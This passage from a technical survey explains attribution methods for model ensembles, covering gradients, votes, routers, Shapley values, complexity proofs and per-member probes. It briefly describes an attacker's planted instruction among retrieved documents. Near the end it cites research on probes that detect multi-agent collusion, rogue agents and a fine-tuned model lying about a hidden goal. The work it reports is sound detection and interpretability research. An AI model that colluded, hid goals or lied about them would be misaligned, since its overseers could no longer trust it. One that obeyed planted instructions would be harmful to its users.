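The weight $s_m$ is the member's share of the total probability. If two members have equal $\lambda_m$ and output probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first member's gradient gets three times the weight of the second's.

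On the hospital scan, the networks' probabilities of pneumonia were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and the system reported no pneumonia. If the researcher attributes the log-probability of pneumonia, the networks' shares are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, so the dissenting network contributes little. For the log-probability of no pneumonia, the networks' probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and the dissenting network's share rises to 0.50.

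The shares also change along the path that integrated gradients follow. If member 1's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 between the baseline and the real input while member 2's stays at 0.2, member 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Member 1's attributions sum to $\log(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.10$, and member 2's sum to 0. The average probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the ensemble's attributions must sum to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Multiplying member 1's attributions by its initial share gives 0.55, which is too low, and multiplying them by its final share gives 0.82, which is too high. No single weight works for every feature either, because a feature that raises member 1's probability early on the path is weighted by a lower share than one that raises it late.

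Gradients still work here. What fails is the shortcut of computing each member's attributions separately and adding them at the end. The repair is to combine the members at every step of the path:

$$\text{IG}_i(\log \bar p) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \sum_m s_m(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial \log p_m}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each member has to return its probability along with its gradient at every step, but the networks can stay on separate machines. Alternatively, the researcher can attribute $\bar p$ itself and keep the simple sum, but the result then explains a change in probability instead of log-probability.

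### Votes

Gradient-based attribution fails on a majority vote because the output changes in steps. Two of the hospital's three networks give pneumonia a probability of 0.55, so brightening one pixel very slightly leaves the vote at two to one. The gradient is therefore zero for every pixel, and if the input is exactly on the boundary between two verdicts, the gradient doesn't exist. Integrated gradients also fail, because they add up zeros along the path and miss the verdict's jump from 0 to 1. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) rules out integrated gradients for ensembles of decision trees, whose outputs also change in steps, because such ensembles lack a well-defined gradient.

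Kinks, unlike jumps, are mostly harmless. But suppose a system reports the higher of two scores, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the two scores are always tied on the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it. Since $\max(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$, replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus solves the problem. Each score then gets half the credit, however closely softplus approximates ReLU. Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the same replacement barely changes the outputs or attributions of a trained network.

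With a jump, by contrast, the choice of smooth stand-in can decide the answer. Suppose an alarm sounds only if two members both vote yes, where member 1 votes yes when $x_1 > 0.5$ and member 2 when $x_2 > 0.5$. The path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses both thresholds at once. A researcher replaces each vote with a steep ramp from 0 to 1 and multiplies the two:

- If member 2's ramp ends at 0.5 and member 1's starts there, the product stays at zero until member 1's ramp begins, and $x_1$ gets all the credit: $(1, 0)$.
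- If the ramps trade places, the result is $(0, 1)$.
- If the ramps coincide, it is $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$.

All of these stand-ins approach the same vote as the ramps get steeper. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) recognized this ambiguity in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, while working on loan decisions, where lenders combine neural networks with decision trees. They removed it by adding axioms about how to divide a jump, and proved that only one method satisfies them all. That method integrates gradients over the smooth stretches of the path and credits each jump to the inputs whose thresholds the path crosses there. The proof covers only jumps at fixed values of single inputs, such as a decision tree's split at "income above 50,000". A vote among neural networks usually flips along slanted or curved boundaries that depend on thousands of pixels at once, which the proof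 doesn't cover.

A simpler fix is to average the members' gradients for the class that won the vote, as *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) does. The result is usable, but it is a map of the members' average score, which can contradict the vote. On the hospital scan, pneumonia wins the vote even though its average probability is 0.40.

A smooth vote can have the same defect. It replaces each network's yes-or-no answer with the S-shaped curve $1/(1 + e^{-k(p - 0.5)})$, where $p$ is the network's probability and $k$ sets the steepness. With $k = 10$, the three softened votes are 0.62, 0.62 and 0.02, which average to 0.42, so the stand-in's verdict is still no pneumonia. With $k = 50$, they average to 0.62, which matches the real vote. Anyone who uses such a curve should at least check that it gives the system's verdict on the input in question. But a very steep curve concentrates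 the credit on the few points of the path where a member changes its vote, and leaves out what moved that member's probability before and after.

### Routers

When a router sends each input to a single member, the ensemble's gradient usually exists, but it leaves out the effect of the routing. Suppose member 1 outputs $3x_2$, member 2 outputs $x_2$, and the router uses member 1 if $x_1 > 0.5$ and member 2 otherwise. At $(1,1)$ the ensemble outputs 3, and its gradient is $(0, 3)$, the same as member 1's. The gradient gives $x_1$ no credit, even though changing $x_1$ to 0 would reduce the output to 1.

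Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ give $x_2$ a score of 2, because its gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 3 on the second. The score for $x_1$ is 0. The scores sum to 2 although the output is 3, because they omit the jump of 1 at the switch. The switch depends only on $x_1$, so Merrill and colleagues' method applies and assigns the jump to $x_1$, giving scores of $(1, 2)$.

Nguyen measured this gap in a real model, OLMoE-1B-7B. It is a single network, but its layers route tokens to experts in the same all-or-nothing way. On 60 questions, the median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 steps and 47% with 200. Normally, more steps shrink the error steadily. When Nguyen froze the routing so that the model used the experts selected for the real input at every point on the path, the gap fell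 to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Switching between experts is therefore the main cause of the gap, but not the only one.

The flawed scores were still informative. Nguyen removed the top-ranked context tokens and measured the effect on the output. The unfrozen model's rankings beat random rankings for 91% of the target tokens. A large gap means the scores don't account for the whole output, but the highest-ranked tokens may well be the right ones.

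When a router chooses between separate models, freezing explains only the chosen member. In the toy example, it gives $(0, 3)$, which sums correctly but doesn't explain why the router picked member 1. The router usually computes a score for each member before choosing, so a researcher can explain the choice separately by attributing the difference between the top two scores.

Another option is to make the choice gradual. *ProbMoE* (2026), which deals with training mixture-of-experts models, explains that in a standard router gradients flow through the continuous weights of the selected experts but not through the selection itself, and proposes a probabilistic selection that is differentiable. In an ensemble, one could replace the choice with a mixture $\sum_i r_i(x) F_i(x)$, where $r_i$ is the router's probability for member $i$. Its gradient is

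$$\sum_i r_i \nabla F_i + \sum_i F_i \nabla r_i,$$

and the second sum credits the features that influenced the routing. But this requires running every member, which a router exists to avoid, and the mixture may give a different output from the system that is actually in use. The random routing of Fu and colleagues needs no such repair, because its selection probabilities don't depend on the input.

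### Text passed between members

When one language model reads another's answer, gradients can't pass through the text between them. A tiny change to the first model's input leaves its output unchanged, and a slightly larger change may replace a whole sentence. If the second model also receives the original question, we can compute the gradient of its output with respect to that question, but this gradient omits the question's influence through the first model's answer.

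Even a single language model has a version of this problem, because it reads its own earlier tokens. In Nguyen's experiments, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution for the next token, and the question received 25%. Nguyen warns that this doesn't show the question mattered little, since the question also shaped the generated text. In a debate, someone making the same mistake would credit one member's sentence about a portable machine and miss the part of the question that prompted it.

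Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, take the gradient one hop at a time. A language model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the probability of its output has a gradient with respect to these numbers. For each text a model receives, they measure how sensitive the probability of the model's actual output is to the tokens in that text. They then keep only the strongest links into each output (one by default) and follow them back from the final answer. Because the method chains the links without multiplying the gradients, it produces a trail of the texts responsible for the answer.

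They used these trails to help another language model rewrite the members' prompts in a system that books hotels, trains and restaurants. With Qwen-3-32B as every member, the share of turns at which the system recorded the customer's request without error rose from 28.9% to 54.4%, compared with 44.4% for a single model. With Llama-3.3-70B, the same variant of the method raised that share from 24.3% to 28.6%, but cut the share of conversations that met the customer's goal from 57% to 7%. Better prompts are only indirect evidence that the attributions are right. They also checked directly whether the trail included the member responsible for the topic, such as trains. The variants whose trails included that member most often also produced the best results with Qwen.

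The repair changes what the attribution measures. Each hop treats the received text as fixed and tests the effect of small changes to its embeddings, so the trail can't show what would have happened if the first model had written something else. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of approximation may miss complex interactions between members. The method also needs access to each member's weights.

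Attribution is easier when models pass each other numbers instead of text. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes a method for chains in which one model's numerical outputs are the next one's inputs, including chains that mix neural networks with decision trees. The method works backward through the chain, assigning credit to each model's inputs and redistributing that credit over the inputs of the model before, much as backpropagation does.

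Some papers on language-model systems describe "textual gradients", which are written critiques rather than derivatives. In *TRACE* (2026), a language model reviews a failed conversation and critiques each component, with a score from 0 to 1 for its part in the failure. In one example, an agent quoted 14 days when the user expected 30. The agent's reply scored 0.2 because the agent had correctly used the information it was given, and the knowledge-base entry got the highest score. Such critiques can cover components that have no derivatives, and they may be right. But the scores are another model's judgments, and no theorem guarantees that they sum to the change in output.

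### Members that divide text differently

Averaging attributions across an ensemble requires every network to use the same input units. One language model's tokenizer may keep "pneumonia" as a single token while another's splits it into "pneum" and "onia", so the two models' lists of token scores have different lengths.

When models split text into different tokens, their scores can be compared by word instead. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *ABLE* to compare 239 language models from 24 families. They spread each token's score evenly over its characters, then added up the character scores in each word. If one model gives "pneumonia" 0.2 and another gives its two pieces 0.3 and 0.1, the word scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and an equal-weight ensemble of the two has a score of 0.3. This conversion keeps each model's total the same, so scores that summed to the change in output still do.

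The procedure loses any detail finer than a word. By convention, it also assigns the score of a space to the word before it. In models whose tokens include the preceding space, one tenth of the score for " pneumonia" (a space and nine letters) would go to the previous word. Wang and colleagues could distinguish related models from unrelated ones with these scores, so the conversion preserves a good deal of information. They didn't use it to explain a combined output, but the arithmetic is the same if that output is an average.

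Integrated gradients are also harder to use on an ensemble because each language model needs its own neutral baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the embedding of a mask token, in a model trained to fill in masked words, where the mask does represent missing information. The paper notes that models trained to write from left to right have no such state, and that an embedding of all zeros is an input they were not trained on. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models because much of the path runs through unrealistic inputs. If two members respond differently to the same meaningless baseline, part of their averaged attribution reflects that difference rather than the text. Wang and colleagues avoided baselines by multiplying the gradient by the embedding at the real input, which needs only one backward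 pass but brings back the flat-spot problem that integrated gradients were meant to solve.

### Credit for internal units

Some gradient methods assign credit to units inside a network, and these run into the same obstacle as probes. *Conductance*, one of the extensions that Lundstrom and colleagues discuss, measures how much of the output's change along the path flows through a given unit. For unit $j$ of member $m$, in an ensemble that averages $M$ outputs, it is

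$$C_{mj} = \frac{1}{M} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_m}{\partial h^{(m)}_j}\, \frac{d h^{(m)}_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

A researcher can compute a gradient-based attribution score for every unit of the joint vector. If the researcher picks one layer in each member, and no connections bypass those layers, the scores sum to the change in the ensemble's output, and the scores within one member sum to that member's contribution. But averaging the scores of unit 40 across members is as meaningless as averaging its activations. Reporting each member's units separately avoids this problem but gives up on a single internal explanation for the system.

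Attribution is also less consistently defined for internal units than for inputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that integrated gradients originally applied only to inputs and that later papers extended them to internal variables in different ways. It describes one widely used formula as technically incorrect, although its results seem to agree closely with the proper version's. Anyone comparing totals across members should at least use the same formula for all of them.

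We can use the shared input to connect the members' internal units without matching them. Lundstrom and colleagues developed a method for finding the neurons responsible for the scores in a chosen region of an attribution map. In the hospital, the inspector could select the corner of the scan that contains the label and run the method on each network. The result would be three lists of neurons tied to the same part of the image, with no correspondence between the neurons on different lists.

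## Which tools need no access to the members' internals?

A *model-agnostic method* treats the whole system as a function. The researcher changes the input, runs the system again and compares the outputs. This works with any combining rule, because the rule is part of the function. The system returns an output for every altered input, even if a vote changes abruptly, a router switches members or one language model passes text to another. The drawback is the number of runs, or *queries*, the method needs. With five members, each query can mean running five networks.

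### Changing parts of the input

The simplest method masks one part of the input at a time, such as a patch of a scan or a sentence of a prompt, and measures how much the output changes. With $n$ parts, this takes $n + 1$ queries, including one for the original input.

Masking fails when either of two parts of the input is enough to produce the same output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that reads several documents to find out when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One document gives the date, and another contains an attacker's instruction to output the same date. Removing either one barely changes the answer's probability, because the other is enough, so both get a score near zero. Testing each document alone avoids this problem but misses documents that support the answer only in combination. If one says that Alice is taller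 than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

The *Shapley value* handles both cases by averaging a part's effect over all orders in which the parts could be added. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

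The router from the previous section uses member 1 (output $3x_2$) if $x_1 > 0.5$ and member 2 (output $x_2$) otherwise. Integrated gradients assigned 0 to $x_1$ at $(1,1)$. Shapley values can be computed from just four of the router's outputs, with 0 replacing a missing feature: $f(0,0) = 0$, $f(1,0) = 0$, $f(0,1) = 1$ and $f(1,1) = 3$. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $x_2$ then contributes 3. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes 1 and $x_1$ then contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, which sum to the output of 3 and include the effect of the switch.

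The researcher still has to decide what replaces a "missing" feature. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three conventions. Baseline Shapley values use a fixed reference input, as in the example. Interventional values use random draws made without regard to the features still present, and conditional values use draws consistent with those features. The three can give different scores for the same system.

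Exact Shapley values require up to $2^n$ queries, so researchers usually sample some of the orders. *TracLLM* reduces the number of queries further when the goal is to find the $K$ most important texts. It divides the texts into $2K$ groups, scores the groups, keeps the best $K$, splits each of those in half and repeats. For 200 texts and $K = 5$, this means at most six rounds of ten groups. The method found 89% of the malicious texts that one attack had planted among the documents for a set of questions.

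*TracLLM* scores texts by the probability of the original answer. An ensemble that averages token probabilities can supply that probability, but a debate may return only text. If it does, the researcher has to run the debate several times for each altered prompt and count how often the answer changes, since even an unaltered prompt can produce different answers.

### Finding a change that flips the output

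Some explanations are conditions instead of scores, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes two kinds. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values could be changed to flip the output. For the hospital's ensemble, a sufficient reason might be a region of the lung and a contrastive reason the label in the corner.

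A single query can confirm that a change flips the output, but finding the smallest change that does so is harder. With 20 patches that can each be shown or blanked, there are 20 ways to blank one patch, 190 ways to blank two and 1,140 ways to blank three. Confirming a sufficient reason by queries alone is harder still, because any untested setting of the other features might change the output. If a proposed reason fixes 5 of 20 yes-or-no features, the other 15 have 32,768 possible settings to check.

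### Replacing the system with a simpler model

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates the system and is easier to explain. LIME, a widely used method, masks random combinations of parts of the input, records the outputs and fits them with a weighted sum whose weights serve as the explanation.

In the *Andor* example, suppose the answer's probability is 1 if either document is present and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit to all four combinations gives each document a weight of 0.5, with a constant of 0.25. Unlike masking, this credits both documents. But with both present, the surrogate predicts $0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25$, which is impossible for a probability. A weighted sum can't represent that the second document adds nothing once the first is present.

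In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for language models that return only text. They collected prompts and responses from the target model and trained a network to score real pairs above mismatched ones. They then used this network to train a second one, the interpreter, to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response. The two networks have 181 million parameters in total. Once trained, the interpreter needs no queries to the target model.

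Rezaee and colleagues tested the scoring network on 500 cases in which one sentence supported the response and another only shared its topic. The network scored the supporting sentence higher in 95.4% of cases, compared with 57.2% for a version trained only to recognize the target's style. But another language model wrote the test cases, so the result shows that the network can recognize support, not that the target relied on those sentences. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal. In an ensemble, replacing a member could also make the surrogate outdated without any visible sign.

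The table gives the costs for a prompt of 20 sentences.

| Method | Queries to the system | For 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mask one part at a time | $n + 1$ | 21 |
| Blank up to two parts in search of a flip | $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ | 211 |
| Shapley values from $p$ sampled orders | up to $p(n-1) + 2$ | 1,902 for 100 orders |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |
| LIME | one per sampled combination | chosen by the researcher |
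| Trained interpreter | many during training, none afterward | 0 per explanation |

### How hard is it to explain a vote exactly?

Exact explanations can be infeasible even with access to the members' weights. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how the computation needed for explanations grows with the size of the ensemble when the researcher has a full description of every member. Its hardness results also apply to researchers who can only make queries, because anyone with the full description can answer those queries.

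They considered ensembles whose inputs are yes-or-no features and whose $k$ members each vote yes or no. In a majority vote, the system outputs yes if at least half the members do, so a tie counts as yes. In a weighted vote, it outputs yes if the weighted sum of the votes is at least zero. They analyzed five kinds of explanation:

- **Checking a sufficient reason:** does a given set of features guarantee the output?
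- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a sufficient reason with at most $d$ features?
- **Minimum change:** can changing at most $d$ features flip the output?
- **Counting completions:** if some features stay fixed, what share of the settings of the others preserves the output?
- **Shapley values:** how much does each feature contribute, if the features are statistically independent?

Complexity theory sorts such problems into classes. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, the usual standard for "efficient". NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers are easy to check in the same way. The class $\Sigma_2^P$ is one level above both, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. A problem is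 *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

| Explanation | One decision tree | Voting trees | One linear model | Voting linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
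| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | polynomial | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Voting makes every kind of explanation harder for trees, and the first three harder for linear models. The last two are hard for a single linear model only if its weights have many digits. With small whole-number weights, they are easy for a single model but still hard for an ensemble.

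Even when every member is small and trivial to explain, the vote can make the ensemble hard to analyze. Suppose each of $n$ tiny trees votes yes when its one condition on three features holds, and $n - 1$ further trees always vote yes. The majority vote is then yes exactly when at least one condition holds. To determine whether the ensemble ever outputs no, we have to determine whether all $n$ conditions can fail together, which is a standard hard problem.

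### Why two linear models are enough

Checking a sufficient reason is easy for one linear model. Each free feature raises or lowers the score, so the researcher sets them all to their worst values and checks whether the output flips. With two members, the worst value for one may be the best for the other.

Bassan and colleagues turn this conflict into a proof using *subset sum*, a well-known NP-complete problem: given positive whole numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a target $T$, do some of the numbers add up to exactly $T$? Let $s = \sum_i z_i x_i$, where each feature $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and define two members:

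- Member 1 votes yes if $T - \tfrac{1}{2} - s \ge 0$, which means $s$ is below $T$.
- Member 2 votes yes if $s - T - \tfrac{1}{2} \ge 0$, which means $s$ is above $T$.

One yes vote out of two is enough for the system to output yes, so it outputs no only when $s$ equals $T$. It outputs yes when the input is all zeros. Calling the empty set a sufficient reason for that output means that the output stays the same whatever the features are, which is true exactly when no subset adds up to $T$.

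For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 10, no subset adds up to the target, so the output never changes. For a target of 11, setting the first and third features to 1 gives $3 + 8 = 11$ and changes the output. An efficient method for checking sufficient reasons would therefore solve subset sum efficiently. The argument doesn't depend on the tie rule, because adding a third member that always votes yes gives the same system without ties.

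Two linear models are hard to explain in the worst case because their weights can have many digits. If all the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can list every pair of scores that the two members can reach, adding one feature at a time. The list stays manageable because many feature settings give the same pair. Proving the full difficulty of finding a minimum sufficient reason takes a more elaborate construction, for which Bassan and colleagues use five linear models.

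### Why a few decision trees are easier

A decision tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches a given leaf. If each of $k$ trees has at most $m$ leaves, there are at most $m^k$ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. For each combination, a computer checks whether one input can satisfy all the leaves' conditions and counts the votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million combinations, but ten such trees give up to $10^{20}$.

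For any fixed number of trees, this makes four of the five explanations computable in polynomial time. The fifth, the minimum sufficient reason, is NP-complete even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are preferable to many shallow ones if explanations matter. But the method has to read the leaves, which someone limited to queries can't do.

### Why neural networks show no gap

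Combining neural networks doesn't move any of these problems into a harder complexity class, because a single network can represent the whole ensemble. That network uses the block-diagonal construction from the section on probes, with extra layers to pass along the outputs of shallower members and a final layer to count the votes. It is only modestly larger than the members combined, so any efficient method for explaining one network would also explain the ensemble.

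The published proof adds up the members' raw scores, which isn't quite a vote: scores of 5, −1 and −1 have a positive sum but a majority for no. The repair is to convert each score $z$ into a vote first, using

$$\text{ReLU}(cz + 1) - \text{ReLU}(cz),$$

which equals 1 if $z \ge 0$ and 0 if $z \le -1/c$. With finitely many possible inputs, some $c$ is large enough that no score falls in between.

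A single neural network is already as hard to explain exactly as an ensemble of networks, for all five kinds of explanation. These results therefore don't show that replacing the hospital's three networks with one would make exact explanations easier.

### What the complexity results assume

The "complete" and "hard" entries in the table are proved without assumptions, but concluding from them that no efficient algorithm exists requires P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. Two comparisons require stronger assumptions. The gap between one tree and many for minimum sufficient reasons requires $\Sigma_2^P$ to be larger than NP, and the claim that the number of trees must appear in the exponent, as in $m^k$, requires FPT ≠ W[1].

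The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. A computer checked every step of the proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the research blog Computational Complexity (2026). The refutation doesn't settle P ≠ NP, which is a weaker claim than exponential-time hypotheses (Beame, *CSE 599I Course Notes*, 2024). Bassan and colleagues call ensembles "exponentially" less interpretable than their members, but P ≠ NP implies only that the computation time grows faster than any polynomial. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied FPT ≠ W[1], which now has less support but could still be true.

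All these results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they don't rule out good estimates from sampled Shapley values or fast exact answers for particular ensembles.

### Averages are easier than votes

Shapley values are linear, like integrated gradients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses this property for ensembles of trees by computing each tree's values separately and adding them up. When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, its Shapley values are the average of the members' values, provided every member uses the same convention for missing features.

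Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing baseline and interventional Shapley values takes polynomial time when an ensemble averages its trees' numerical outputs, but that computing even baseline values is NP-hard when the trees vote.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the features satisfies every clause in a list of $m$ clauses, each involving at most three features. They add a switch feature and build one tree per clause, which votes yes if the clause holds and the switch is on. Another $m - 1$ trees always vote no. A majority of the $2m - 1$ trees is $m$, so the system outputs yes only if the switch is on and every clause holds. With all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input, the Shapley calculation runs through every setting of the features. The switch gets a positive value exactly when some setting satisfies all the clauses, so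 computing that value solves 3-SAT.

If the ensemble averages the same trees instead, the switch's Shapley value is the average of its values in the individual trees. Each tree involves at most four features, and the calculation doesn't require checking whether all the clauses can be true at once.

Averaging the members' Shapley values gives the Shapley values of the ensemble's average output, before the system applies any threshold. In the hospital example, it gives the Shapley values of the 0.40 probability of pneumonia, but not those of the verdict "no pneumonia", because the system reaches that verdict by comparing the average with a cutoff.

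Averaging the members' outputs also doesn't make exact Shapley values easy to compute when they are hard to compute for each member. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) found that exact Shapley values are tractable for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activation functions. For an average of such networks, the researcher can estimate each member's values from sampled feature orders and average the estimates.

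### Removing or replacing whole members

A researcher can also vary which members are included. If the members run independently, this takes little compute, because the researcher runs each one once, records its output and applies the combining rule to any subset of the recorded outputs. Five members have only 32 subsets, and none requires another network run. In a debate, removing a member changes what the others read, so the researcher has to rerun the debate for every subset.

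Removing one member at a time can make every member appear irrelevant, which is the same weakness that masking one document at a time has. Suppose three members have weights of 3, 2 and 2, and the system outputs yes if the yes votes have a total weight of at least 4. If all three vote yes, the total is 7. Removing the first leaves 4 and removing either of the others leaves 5, so the output never changes.

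For Shapley values, the researcher adds the members in every possible order and notes whose vote brings the total to 4:

| Order of weights | Running total | Deciding member |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 (B), 2 (C) | 3, 5, 7 | B |
| 3, 2 (C), 2 (B) | 3, 5, 7 | C |
| 2 (B), 3, 2 (C) | 2, 5, 7 | A, with weight 3 |
| 2 (B), 2 (C), 3 | 2, 4, 7 | C |
| 2 (C), 3, 2 (B) | 2, 5, 7 | A, with weight 3 |
| 2 (C), 2 (B), 3 | 2, 4, 7 | B |

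Each member casts the deciding vote in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. The first member holds 43% of the weight but has no more influence than the others, because any two members can reach the threshold and no member can reach it alone. With weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1 and the same threshold, the last member has no influence, because the others' total is always 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 1 never raises it from below 4 to 4 or more. Marzouk and colleagues note that deciding whether a voter is powerless in this sense is coNP-complete in general, although five members are few enough to check every subset.

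Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, apply Shapley values to ensembles of classifiers that output probabilities. For an example with a known label, each of the $m$ members contributes its probability for the correct label, divided by $m$. A group of members wins the game, meaning it classifies the example correctly, if its contributions sum to at least a threshold. A member's Shapley value is the chance that it turns a losing group into a winning one when the members join in random order. A second version of the game assigns responsibility for mistakes.

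A network's Shapley value can depend heavily on how removal is defined. Suppose the hospital's patient doesn't have pneumonia, and the three networks give the correct answer probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. If the sum is always divided by three, even when a network is removed, they contribute 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, only all three together win, so each gets a Shapley value of one third. But a hospital that removed a network would probably average the remaining ones. Then any group with the third network averages at least 0.60 and wins, while any group without it averages 0.45 and loses, so the third network's Shapley value is 1 and the others' are 0. Anyone reporting Shapley values should therefore state what happens to the combining rule when a network is removed.

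Replacing a member, unlike removing one, keeps the ensemble the same size. The researcher can swap in an older version of the same network, or one trained from a different random seed, and leave the combining rule as it is. The result measures the difference between the two networks, which is often what someone considering an update needs to know. It doesn't measure how much the ensemble depends on having that member.

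For large ensembles, Rozemberczki and Sarkar's Troupe algorithm approximates the Shapley values in a number of steps proportional to $m^2$ per example and averages them over a labeled dataset. On data from Reddit, GitHub and Twitch, they found that complex classifiers were often responsible for both correct and incorrect decisions, so a high value for correct decisions is no evidence that a member is harmless.

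### Ensembles that record an author for every token

Fu and colleagues choose one language model at random to write each token. This matches averaging the models' probabilities, because the chance of a token is the chance of choosing each model times the chance that the model writes it, added up over the models. In their tests on a set of school mathematics problems, a pair of Qwen models scored similarly with the two methods, at 83.14% with conventional averaging and 82.97% with random selection.

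The method works only if the system samples its tokens, and many systems always take the most probable token instead. Suppose member 1 gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and member 2 gives it 0.4, with "no" as the only alternative. The average for "yes" is 0.65, so a conventional ensemble always outputs "yes". If the system picked a member at random and took that member's most probable token, it would output "no" half the time.

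When a single member produces each token, the system can log which member it was. That member's activations and output probabilities at that step produced the token, so a researcher can apply single-network tools to that member without asking how the outputs were combined.

The log gives less information about why the token appeared, because the system chooses the author at random, regardless of the text. If two equally weighted members give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first will be the author in 90% of the cases where the token appears, which is the probability share from the previous section. Even when the log lists the second member as the author, the first would very likely have written the same token. A researcher could see both probabilities with conventional averaging, but with random selection has to run the other members again on the same text to recover them.

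Each member's output also depends on what the others wrote. In Fu and colleagues' system, a member can skip the steps at which it isn't chosen, but before its next turn it processes all the tokens it missed. Suppose one member writes "The scan shows no" and another adds "pneumonia". The second member wrote the key word, but the first had already made the diagnosis negative. Counting each member's tokens would miss this.

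Knowing which member chose each token doesn't attribute the whole text to any one member. Suppose member 1 always writes A, member 2 always writes B, and the two have equal weights. A two-token text is then AA, AB, BA or BB, each with a probability of one quarter, so half the time the system produces a text that neither member would write alone. Choosing one member for the entire text would avoid this, but it would produce only AA and BB, which doesn't match the token-by-token average. To measure a member's effect on whole texts, the researcher has to remove that member, generate many new texts and compare them with the originals.

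## How are probes used on each member in turn?

If researchers can record each member's activations, the most direct approach is to train a separate probe on each member and combine the probes' scores. The members' internal coordinates don't need to match, because each probe is used only on its own network and outputs a single score.

### From activations to a verdict on the system

Suppose an inspector wants a warning whenever the hospital's networks register the text label in the corner of a scan. The inspector starts by recording each network's activations on the inputs it receives in use. All three networks receive the same scans, but members of other systems may receive different inputs. If a router divides the work, the training data for each member's probe should come from the inputs that the router sends to that member. If the members debate, the recorded input has to include the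 other members' messages, because a long discussion before a question may change a model's activations on it.

The inspector must next choose which layers to probe, and published practice varies. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used five neighboring layers near the middle of each language model, such as layers 26 to 30 of 64. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, got their best results from the final layer, where their detector scored 0.95 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. It scored 0.86 in the middle layers and 0.71 in the early ones. Because there is no agreed rule, the inspector has to compare several layers in each member,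 using cases kept out of training.

The inspector then trains a probe on each member and checks it, for example with the random-label controls described earlier. The test cases should differ from the training cases in more than their details. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) scored each case with a probe trained without that case's scenario or instruction wording.

The same labeled examples can be used to train a probe for every member if the label depends only on the text, such as whether an answer contradicts a document earlier in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set of 163,016 conversations with labels of this kind. Other labels depend on the member itself. In one of their tests, two fine-tuned models denied having a hidden goal in identical words, but only one was lying. A probe on the activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of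 0.995.

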